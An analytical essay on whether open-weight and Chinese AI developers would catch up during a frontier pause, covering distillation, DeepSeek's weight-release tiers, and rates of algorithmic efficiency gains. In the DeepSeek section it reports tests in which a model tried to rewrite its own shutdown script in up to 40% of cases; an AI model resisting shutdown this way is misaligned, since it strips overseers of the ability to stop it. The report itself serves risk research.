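Past lags don't show what open-weight developers would do if frontier development paused. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that people planning a slowdown should ask how large the gap would be if the American companies slowed down. It distinguishes Chinese developers' own chips, researchers and data from the help they get from the United States, which includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training tasks, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in research. A frontier pause would cut off only some of this help.

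Misuse also depends on whether the developer releases the weights. A follower that trained a model capable of the bank attack might sell access and keep the weights private. Criminals would then have to steal the model or get around its safeguards.

### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks how companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute stay so close to them. These companies can invent better methods, copy the leaders' ideas, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. To close the gap, a method has to help followers more than leaders, because one that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

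Ho doubts that followers invent faster than leaders. A shortage of chips pushes a company like DeepSeek to try risky ideas that might save a lot of compute, and some of them have worked. But developers spend most of their compute on experiments, so a company with more chips can test more ideas. Some methods also save more compute in larger runs. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Most of the biggest advances, including reasoning models, have come from companies with a lot of compute.

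Developers clearly do copy each other's ideas. Within seven months of AlphaFold 2's first appearance, a small academic team with only a rough outline of how it worked came close to reproducing it. Their program scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and took about half the compute. Several developers also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, partly because they knew such models were possible.

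Ho still doesn't think copying can make up for a tenfold gap. A follower that learned every secret of a new model on release day would need perhaps three more months to train its own, and the leaders would keep advancing during that time. Z.ai and MiniMax spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could copy the results. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models.

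Only a follower's own methods can take it past the frontier. Copying and distillation mainly help it reach what somebody else has already done.

### What a stronger model can teach

Ho finds distillation the most convincing explanation for how followers keep up. The clearest evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used its R1 model to train several sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. To get the same score on GPQA, the distilled models needed several times less compute in their first stage of training. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they needed at least hundreds of times less. The table gives their scores, including those on AIME, a harder mathematics contest. Size is the number of weights a model uses for each token.

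| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model still solved most of the MATH problems, but on GPQA it scored only a little above the 25% expected from guessing. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the teacher's full range of skills.

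Distillation seems to save less compute across many skills. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on one-sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its training and so explains at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do much worse on some tests, particularly of factual recall. Ho guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold but less than tenfold, and acknowledges that the evidence is thin.

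The saving can be much larger for a narrow set of skills. This matters for misuse because a gang that wants to attack a bank doesn't need its model to be good at unrelated tasks.

Distillation also has limits that extra data won't remove. Developers usually train reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from its successes and failures. A stronger model's answers can give a follower a good start, but the follower still has to build the tasks and pay for the computing needed to attempt them.

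### The accusations against three Chinese companies

In February 2026, the leading American companies' complaints about distillation became much more specific. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

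By Anthropic's count, MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which can supply the scores for reinforcement learning, and write out the reasoning behind finished answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. If that is right, MiniMax thought the new model was much more useful than the previous one for training its own models.

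The three cases probably support different conclusions because the volumes differ so much. Ho uses an estimate of 10,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, MiniMax got about 130 billion tokens, Moonshot 34 billion and DeepSeek 1.5 billion. For comparison, DeepSeek's own distillation of R1 into Qwen took about 4 billion. MiniMax therefore had plenty of data to improve a model. DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude were too few to explain much of its progress, though it may also have learned from other companies' models.

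Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the three companies "with high confidence", based on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, what other companies saw. It also has an interest in the conclusion, because it supports export controls on chips and argues that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models and so doesn't show that the controls have failed. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, places the accusations in a longer dispute about where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate when a company uses it on its own models.

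The argument resumed in July, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and some people again credited distillation. In a podcast about the release, *Open models recap*, the researcher Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, think many of the claims about distillation are bad and give several other reasons for Moonshot's success. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points out that borrowing also goes in both directions. Well-known American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models. That shows the Chinese models are useful, but not that Moonshot could have made Kimi K3 without distillation.

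### When no stronger teacher arrives

During a frontier pause, open-weight developers would have no new, stronger closed models to distil, but they could still distil existing ones and use them to write code and check experiments.

Suppose a follower has a share *r* of a leader's compute, and distillation makes that compute go *d* times as far. Its compute and methods together improve by a factor of *g* each year. It then matches a leader's new model after

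ln(1 / (*r* × *d*)) / ln *g* years.

Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and its compute and methods each improve threefold a year, so that *g* is 9. If distillation saves it a factor of three to five, it catches up after about four to seven months. This agrees with the measured lag in hacking, though the inputs are rough guesses. Without distillation, *d* is 1 and the follower needs almost 13 months.

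Losing the teacher model therefore adds six to nine months. In the bank example, a two-year pause would delay the open-weight model from month 11 to between months 17 and 20.

The true delay could be shorter, because the follower would still get some help from the old teacher models. It could be longer if the follower's methods improved more slowly without a leader to copy.

A pause might even give followers more compute. The leading companies would need fewer chips for training, and cloud providers could rent the spare ones to others. Epoch AI notes that Chinese developers already rent chips from cloud providers. A government that wanted followers to slow down would have to monitor rented computing power as well as exported chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, but wants democratic countries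 to set a slower pace and keep their controls on chip exports.

The frontier has come close to stalling once before. Cloutier and colleagues report that the best models stayed near GPT-4's level until late 2024 because OpenAI was mostly making them cheaper and faster. Open-weight developers kept advancing and drew level in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on a combined scale against 95.5 for GPT-4o. They didn't overtake, and by then OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, which reopened the gap.

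This is weak evidence that followers close the gap and then slow down, because the tests of that period had become too easy to reveal much of a lead. OpenAI also never stopped its research, so nobody found out whether a follower would have invented reasoning models a year later.

### Whether followers could lead

Lambert had expected the gap between open and closed models to grow as training became more expensive, but in July thought it was shrinking. Lambert and Brand suspect Chinese companies get more from each dollar. They describe teams of 200 or 300 people, mostly in their mid-twenties, who concentrate on making one model very good. The companies also have far fewer customers than OpenAI or Anthropic, so they can use more of their chips for training.

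Chinese developers' supply of chips has also improved. Lambert thinks they greatly increased their use of chips obtained around the export restrictions, including chips in countries such as Malaysia, in the six to nine months before July 2026. LongCat, the AI team of the delivery company Meituan, says it trained a model entirely on Chinese chips, and Brand believes it. Chinese developers have also begun to buy training data and tasks from outside suppliers, as American companies do.

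These are good reasons to expect followers to continue through a pause, but weaker reasons to expect them to advance as quickly once they are in the lead. When Lambert wrote about the low cost of Chinese models, a Moonshot engineer replied that it helps to be catching up instead of pushing the frontier. A company would lose that saving once it caught up with a paused frontier.

Some evidence from the autumn also points to a widening gap. The Chinese entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng notes in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) that no Chinese model was in the top ten of the latest index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth with 47. Qi thinks American companies are pulling ahead partly because their own models now speed up their research. If so, a frontier pause would stop that advantage from growing, since the paused companies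 would have no stronger models to do research with. Meanwhile, the followers could still pay for much the same AI research help as before.

If frontier developers paused, at least one trailing developer could probably surpass their best models, though this would take longer and cost more than catching up did. Even then, that developer might not let outsiders download the resulting model.

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

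DeepSeek has had a poor record on safety testing before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that the company seems to have released its V3.2 model without first running any safety tests. On 3 December 2026, however, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy on when it would withhold a model's weights.

DeepSeek now decides separately whether to offer a model through its own service and whether to publish the weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). When it considers publishing a model's weights, it tests the model without the safeguards that its service adds.

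A service's safeguards can make a large difference to a model's behaviour. In tests by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of cases without the service's safeguards and in 12% with them.

DeepSeek looks at four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. For each, it compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models available through an online service. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that a model gets a separate rating for each danger, regardless of its general ability.

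- **L1:** the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish it after an ordinary assessment.
- **L2:** the model equals or beats the strongest open-weight model but is below the closed frontier. DeepSeek has to do more analysis before it publishes.
- **L3:** the model equals or beats the closed frontier. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless it documents a sufficient safety margin.

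According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, the conditions for L2 require DeepSeek to apply its safety measures strictly and prefer those that still work after release. It must also test the model without safeguards, consider releasing it in stages, and get the explicit approval of its ethics committee. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's managers and staff.

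The safety margin in L3 is the distance to a "red line". DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an earlier report from the laboratory, defines a red line as an intolerable level of risk and a yellow line as an early warning. L3 would therefore let DeepSeek publish even the strongest hacking model in the world if its own analysis found the model far enough from the red line.

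The policy may not survive, either. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December.

### How those tiers would behave during a pause

DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other developers have released, so a pause would change how strict they are. A company that stays some months behind the closed frontier never reaches L3 while the frontier keeps moving, but would reach it after the same number of months if the frontier stood still.

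Suppose closed models score 100 on a hacking test today, DeepSeek's score 90, and both gain two points a month. In a year, DeepSeek's new model would score 114. The table shows how it would be rated, depending on what others have done by then.

| Situation after a year | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Rating of DeepSeek's model at 114 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 124 | 112 | L2 |
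| Frontier pause, nobody has published a model above the frontier | 100 | 99 | L3 |
| Frontier pause, another developer has published a stronger model | 100 | 116 | Both L1 and L3 |

Without a pause, DeepSeek could publish the model after extra checks, but under a frontier pause it would have to withhold the same model unless it could document the safety margin. A frontier pause would make DeepSeek's policy stricter specifically for capabilities that no model has had before, such as the ability to carry out the bank attack.

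It would not slow the spread of capabilities below the old frontier. DeepSeek could publish a model scoring 99, and after that any model scoring 98 would be L1. The ability to carry out the hospital attack, which a closed model already had before the pause, might therefore spread almost as quickly as it would have otherwise.

The policy also depends on DeepSeek's rivals. If another company released an open-weight model scoring 116, DeepSeek's model, at 114, would be below the best open-weight model but above the closed frontier. The policy's tiers would then conflict, and DeepSeek could reasonably argue that withholding its weaker model no longer protected anybody.

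Leading companies could also affect the rating, because the comparison uses closed models available through an online service. If those companies withdrew their best models from sale during the pause, the L3 threshold would fall, and DeepSeek would have to start withholding weights earlier.

### How many companies would have to hold back

CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with strong models that they release as open weights. (CNAS is an American think tank.) If each of the seven had only one chance in five of publishing a dangerous model, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would publish is

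1 − 0.8^7 ≈ 79%.

Chinese open-weight developers don't decide independently, because they watch each other and answer to the same government. Like DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent are being cautious. 观察者网 reports that both recently announced measures to reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models, so that publishing the weights is less risky. But further training can sometimes restore abilities that a developer has removed, and one company's policy gives little protection, as the calculation shows.

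Companies also change their minds about whether to release open models. In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an essay in favour of them. By April 2026, according to Epoch AI, Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, and then said it would "eventually" offer open versions. Alibaba has published most of its Qwen models since 2024 but kept the best ones closed. In July 2026 it said its next large model would be open, and in December it published a smaller one, Qwen4-35B-A3B. Baidu had dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek published R1.

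Commercial reasons for openness might weaken if a follower took the lead during a pause. A company that is behind can publish its model to attract attention, staff and investors. If it also lacks the chips to serve many customers, it gives up little revenue by letting others run the model. A company with the best model could charge a lot for access and would lose much of that income by publishing. MiniMax has already made its licences more restrictive. I don't expect every follower to make the same choice, and one that wanted to undercut American companies might publish because it had taken the lead.

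### Beijing and Washington

The Chinese government could decide for all its developers whether they keep publishing weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, says it certainly has the means to stop them. The government evidently didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

Open models benefit China by putting its technology into products around the world and undercutting expensive American services. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that countries should encourage open source, but Webster points out that he also called for security and control in the same speech. Some observers took Xi's support for open source as a firm commitment, but Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

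Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, because the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely. A hacking threat to Chinese interests seems a more likely cause. The American and British institutes had found Chinese models well behind the best American ones at hacking. During a frontier pause, a Chinese open-weight model could become the world's best hacking tool, and it could be used against Chinese banks and hospitals. Beijing's tolerance of open-weight releases so far is therefore poor evidence of what it would allow during a pause.

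Researchers have found no binding Chinese rule on this in the documents they have studied. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a national safety framework from September 2025 that covers the spread of open models and the misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but the framework is only guidance. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, find that state support has contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models, and see no guarantee that this support will continue.

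American rules have mostly not restricted published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published ones. In May the Trump administration announced it would withdraw the whole rule. California's SB 53, passed later that year, requires large developers to publish safety plans but doesn't forbid them to publish weights. The plans must cover models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, about 25 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1.

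A stricter American law could stop American companies from publishing open-weight models, but it couldn't stop Chinese companies. The US government could make Chinese models harder for American businesses to use, but that would do little to stop a criminal who had already downloaded one. A pause that covered publication of the strongest open-weight models would need China's agreement, or at least a Chinese government decision that had the same effect.

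### Measuring how dependent followers are

The most useful evidence would come from cases in which a leading company had a new capability and kept followers from accessing the model. Mythos Preview was partly such a case, because only selected partners had it until Anthropic began selling a model of the same class to the general public in June 2026. In mid-August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which nearly matches Mythos Preview at building attacks.

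Z.ai thus had at most about two months with a comparable model on the market to learn from, unless it had secret access to Mythos Preview. It may not have needed one, because a computer can check whether an attack works, which lets reinforcement learning proceed without another model's answers. This is a reason to think followers depend less on leaders for hacking than for other skills. But Z.ai could still learn from other closed models, and it knew from Anthropic's announcement that the goal was achievable.

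Qi writes that American companies are now trying to limit how far their models' abilities spread, which forces followers to rely on their own data and methods. A Kimi model's fall to twelfth on the index Qi cites doesn't show how much these restrictions mattered, because Artificial Analysis changed the index in late October, adding harder tasks and more private tests. The same model ranked fourth on the previous version. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the closed frontier in December.

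*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed the main training run of its next model from November to January. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, given that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. This small test of slowing down has just begun, but by itself it will provide little evidence about followers, because they can learn from OpenAI's and Google's new models in the meantime.

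A better test would compare followers' lag across skills. If several leading companies restricted access at about the same time, and the lag then grew in fields where a computer can't check the answers but stayed the same in hacking, reduced distillation would be the likely reason. A frontier pause would then delay followers more in fields like laboratory biology than in the kind of cyberattack that Z.ai has already learned to train models for.

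## How fast the compute needed for a capability falls, and whether a pause slows it

Unlike a company such as Z.ai, the gang in the hospital example can't pay for a large training run, but the run it would need keeps getting smaller. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If chip prices stayed the same, a run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million after a little over four years at the low rate, or less than 14 months at the high rate. A pause might change the rate, depending on where the savings come from.

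### Two ways to measure the fall

The simplest way to estimate how fast the compute needed for a capability falls is to pick a level of capability and find every model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. A researcher then plots these models by release date, with compute on a logarithmic scale, and fits a line whose slope gives the yearly fall.

Each line rests on only a few models, so a single pair can produce an absurd estimate. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

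The other method is to fit a statistical model to many AI models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a standard formula for the loss,

*L* = *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*,

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of training text, and the other letters on the right are constants. They then let each weight and each piece of text count for more as the years went by. If better methods halve the weights needed every *T_N* months and the text needed every *T_D* months, then the compute needed, which is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, halves every

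1 / (1/*T_N* + 1/*T_D*) months.

Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). At that rate, the compute needed falls 2.7-fold each year, which later work usually rounds to 3.

This is the figure behind the threefold rate in MIRI's treaty, but it is now mostly of historical interest. It covers only pre-training (the long first stage of training), and its data end before reasoning models appeared. Ho and colleagues also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI reports that the researcher Parker Whitfill has criticized this assumption, arguing that it could bias the estimate in either direction and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

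Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and replaced loss with a combined benchmark score, *C*. They assumed that

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*,

where *F* is training compute, *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the developer's methods and data. To find *k*, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe. This gave *k* = 0.168. Among the best models, leaving out distilled ones, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell each year by a factor of

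e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The result depends heavily on the choice of Llama models. Llama 2 alone gives a 4-fold fall, while Llama 3.1 alone gives a 20-fold fall. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1- to 50-fold.

### Scher's estimate and the objections to it

Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's treaty, concluded in December 2025 that 3-fold a year was much too low an estimate of catch-up progress. Scher drew trend lines at a dozen score levels on the Artificial Analysis index, an average of ten benchmarks, using models released between 2023 and 2025. The slopes ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16-fold. An average weighted toward the lines Scher trusted most was almost 60-fold.

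As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the compute and did better on benchmarks. At that pace, the compute needed for a capability falls about 40-fold a year. After weighing this against earlier research, Scher settled on 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

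The main critic in the comments first suspected that two models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, had distorted the result. Both used a lot of compute for their capability, so almost any successor would look efficient. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16 and an average of 44, and the critic withdrew the claim.

The critic's other argument, that the method's results varied widely, was better. Depending on the capability level and which compute estimates Scher included, they ranged from almost no progress to a more than billionfold fall in the compute needed each year. Scher agreed that nobody should trust a particular number from the method, but pointed out that most of the results were well above threefold a year.

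Scher and the critic also disagreed about what to count. Scher accepted that newer models may score well partly because developers train for the benchmarks or because test questions leak into the training data. Reasoning models are harder to account for because they do more computation for each answer, which reduces the training compute they need but makes them more expensive to run. Scher counted the full reduction in training compute, since running costs are small compared with many bad actors' budgets, while the critic thought running costs mattered for the hardest tasks models can do. Scher is probably right about an attack on a single hospital, but a criminal who wanted to attack thousands of targets would care more about the cost of each attempt.

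Scher and the critic ended up with similar forecasts. Scher predicted that by September 2026 some model would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score on the Artificial Analysis index with a twentieth of its training compute, and the critic expected about a thirteenth. Artificial Analysis has since changed the index, which makes the forecasts hard to check.

Anson Ho, who led both statistical studies, gave a new estimate for Epoch AI in 2026. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a capability, counting all stages of training, falls tenfold each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though Ho says the numbers might change from one day to the next. A yearly factor of *r* corresponds to a halving time of 12 / log₂ *r* months.

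| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Best models, without distilled ones | 6-fold (1–50) | 4.6 months |
| Scher, median line | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 3 months |
| Scher, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60-fold | 2 months |
| Scher, overall guess | Catch-up | 20-fold (2–200) | 2.8 months |
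| Epoch AI, 2026 | All stages of training | 10-fold (2–50) | 3.6 months |

These estimates are not fully independent, because Scher used Epoch AI's training compute figures and Ho's guess takes Scher's result into account. Still, in all of them, training gets cheaper much faster than chips do.

### Why these rates don't apply to new capabilities

A line on the graph starts with a model that already has the capability. Suppose a leading company uses 100 units of compute to train the first model that can shut down a hospital, and a follower distils it into a model that takes 5 units. The line shows a 20-fold fall, but only because it leaves out the 100 units used to train the first model. The follower could not have reached the capability with 5 units without that model.

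No one has yet built a model that can carry out the bank attack, so there is no teacher model whose outputs could be used to train others to do it. Applying Scher's rate to the attack would therefore assume savings that are available only once such a model exists.

Ho and colleagues offer a better starting point for new capabilities because they left out distilled models. On their scale, the best models improved by 0.55 points a year while compute was growing. They estimate that better methods and data alone would add about 0.3 points a year if training compute stayed the same. Without a pause, the first model capable of the bank attack was due in month 3. If the leaders froze the size of their training runs but went on improving their methods, they would need

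3 × 0.55 / 0.3 ≈ 5.5 months.

The 0.3 figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, so the estimate ranges from just over three months to more than sixteen. It also applies to a cap on compute, under which the leaders keep training, rather than to a frontier pause. During a frontier pause, a follower with less compute than the leaders would also have to make up the difference.

### Savings that grow with the size of the run

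If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have risen a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI finds this hard to believe, since the two models' algorithms don't look that different. Either the estimates are badly wrong or most of the savings come from something other than steadily finding new algorithms.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced the components of a small modern transformer one at a time with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, the design that most language models used before it. Together, all the tested improvements reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying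 their separate savings.

They then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating the trend to a typical large run of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, gives a 352-fold saving from the transformer. Another 3.7-fold came from a correction in 2022, when researchers realised they had been training models that were too large on too little text. All other changes contributed 2.6-fold. Together, these multiply to about 3,400-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes, which both depend on scale, account for 88% of that.

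If this is right, much of what looked like constant invention came from using one invention in larger and larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of progress depends on which model is used for comparison. The efficiency of a series of ever larger modern models seems to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but the same models have a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer.

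Small developers would also benefit much less than large ones. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, better algorithms may have cut the compute needed only about 20-fold over the whole decade, less than the 32-fold hardware gain from Moore's law. A gang could therefore wait a long time for better algorithms to bring a frontier model within its budget, unless it can use a stronger model to train its own. Ho and colleagues had already warned that their estimate was not good evidence that very small models could match much larger ones.

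But the conclusion depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest model in these experiments had fewer than 30 million weights. According to Epoch AI, the first version of the paper used runs of at most 10^18 FLOP to predict what happens at 10^23 FLOP, 100,000 times larger. That version found a total reduction in compute of over 20,000-fold by 2025, while the revised version, which stops at 2023, finds 3,360-fold. Nobody has tuned LSTMs carefully at large scales, so the transformer's real advantage could be smaller than estimated. Gundlach and colleagues also leave out reinforcement learning, which accounts for much of the progress since 2023.

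*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, uses the first version's figures to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen if training runs had stopped growing. It halved about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as runs grew, but would have halved about every 13 months if runs had been fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Almost all of that slower fall would still have come from the switch to the transformer. Forethought concludes that a hard limit on training runs would hold up better than MIRI expected and that governments would have less need to restrict research.

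This is encouraging for supporters of a cap, but 10^18 FLOP is a millionth of the treaty's limit, and the halving time depends on the size of the run. Nobody has measured it near 10^24 FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still lists efficiency estimates at several scales among the data that researchers need. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also works better at large scales, because a small model succeeds too rarely to learn much, but it has found no conclusive evidence.

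### Savings from better data

Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the improvement came from better training data instead. In 2019 developers trained on web pages with little cleaning. They now filter the pages, carefully choose how much of each kind of text to include, and add text that experts or other AI models have written for the tasks they care about. Companies spend billions of dollars on this, which would be odd if it had little effect. Millidge thinks algorithms such as reinforcement learning have recently begun to matter more, but adds that reinforcement learning started to work partly because better data had made models good enough to get some answers right.

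Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured how much newer text and newer training recipes each reduce the compute needed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed 12-fold, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it 3.7-fold.

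Together, the two changes reduced the compute needed by only about 1.6-fold a year, roughly half the rate in the older statistical study. Patel and Han give several reasons to expect larger savings at the frontier. Their runs were too small to benefit from scale-dependent methods, and they left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Filtering, however, could save less at the frontier, because a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one has capacity to spare and may do better with more text of lower average quality.

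Work on a larger budget supports the same conclusion. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, looks at nanochat, a program that can train a model as good as GPT-2 for $73. Training GPT-2 itself cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the price has fallen about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes, who doesn't claim to be an expert, guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning algorithms for 5, and code that makes fuller use of the chips for 2.5. Without the cheaper hardware, the price would have fallen a little less than twofold a year.

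Data and scale probably both matter, but a cap on compute would affect them differently. Once training runs stop growing, a scale-dependent method that everyone already uses can't reduce the compute needed any further. Data can improve without larger runs, because a developer under a cap can still filter text, pay experts to write more of it and compare the results in small experiments. Epoch AI points out that models improved in the year before its 2026 estimate although training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by larger runs. This is a reason not to rely on a cap alone.

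Better data can only help so much, though. Patel and Han mostly compared different selections from the same stock of web pages, and the gains from more careful selection are limited. Some of the most useful data comes from stronger models, and a pause would stop new frontier models from appearing.

### What compute caps would have stopped in the past

Researchers also need compute to find better methods, so a strict enough cap might slow that research. To test this, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including those from the earlier models they built on. For each one, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total compute of the experiments and the speed of the hardware.

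About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a cap of eight H100 chips, and about half under a cap on total compute at the level used to train GPT-2. At least half could therefore have come from a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under MIRI's treaty. One is the transformer, whose inventors used a single machine with eight chips from 2016, about a hundredth as fast as eight H100s.

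Nine of the innovations needed almost no total compute, because they do the same calculation more efficiently and researchers can check them without training a whole model. But they can still need a lot of hardware at once. For example, developing ZeRO, a method for spreading a model over many chips, required the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett's count could be off in either direction. It leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scales, so the research took more compute than the papers report. But researchers with plenty of chips had no reason to economise, and they would probably have managed with less under a cap. The study doesn't cover post-training or closed developers' secret methods. It also weights every innovation equally, though the half that a cap would have blocked could have been worth much more than the half it would have allowed.

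The compute needed for new innovations is also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. A compute cap that would have barely slowed research in 2020 might then slow it noticeably.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguish compute-independent advances, which help at any scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs. They tested five methods on two small models, with about 50 million and 110 million weights, and measured how many training steps each method saved. The table shows the factor by which each method cut the compute needed. A figure below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

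| Method | Expected type | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| First three combined | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

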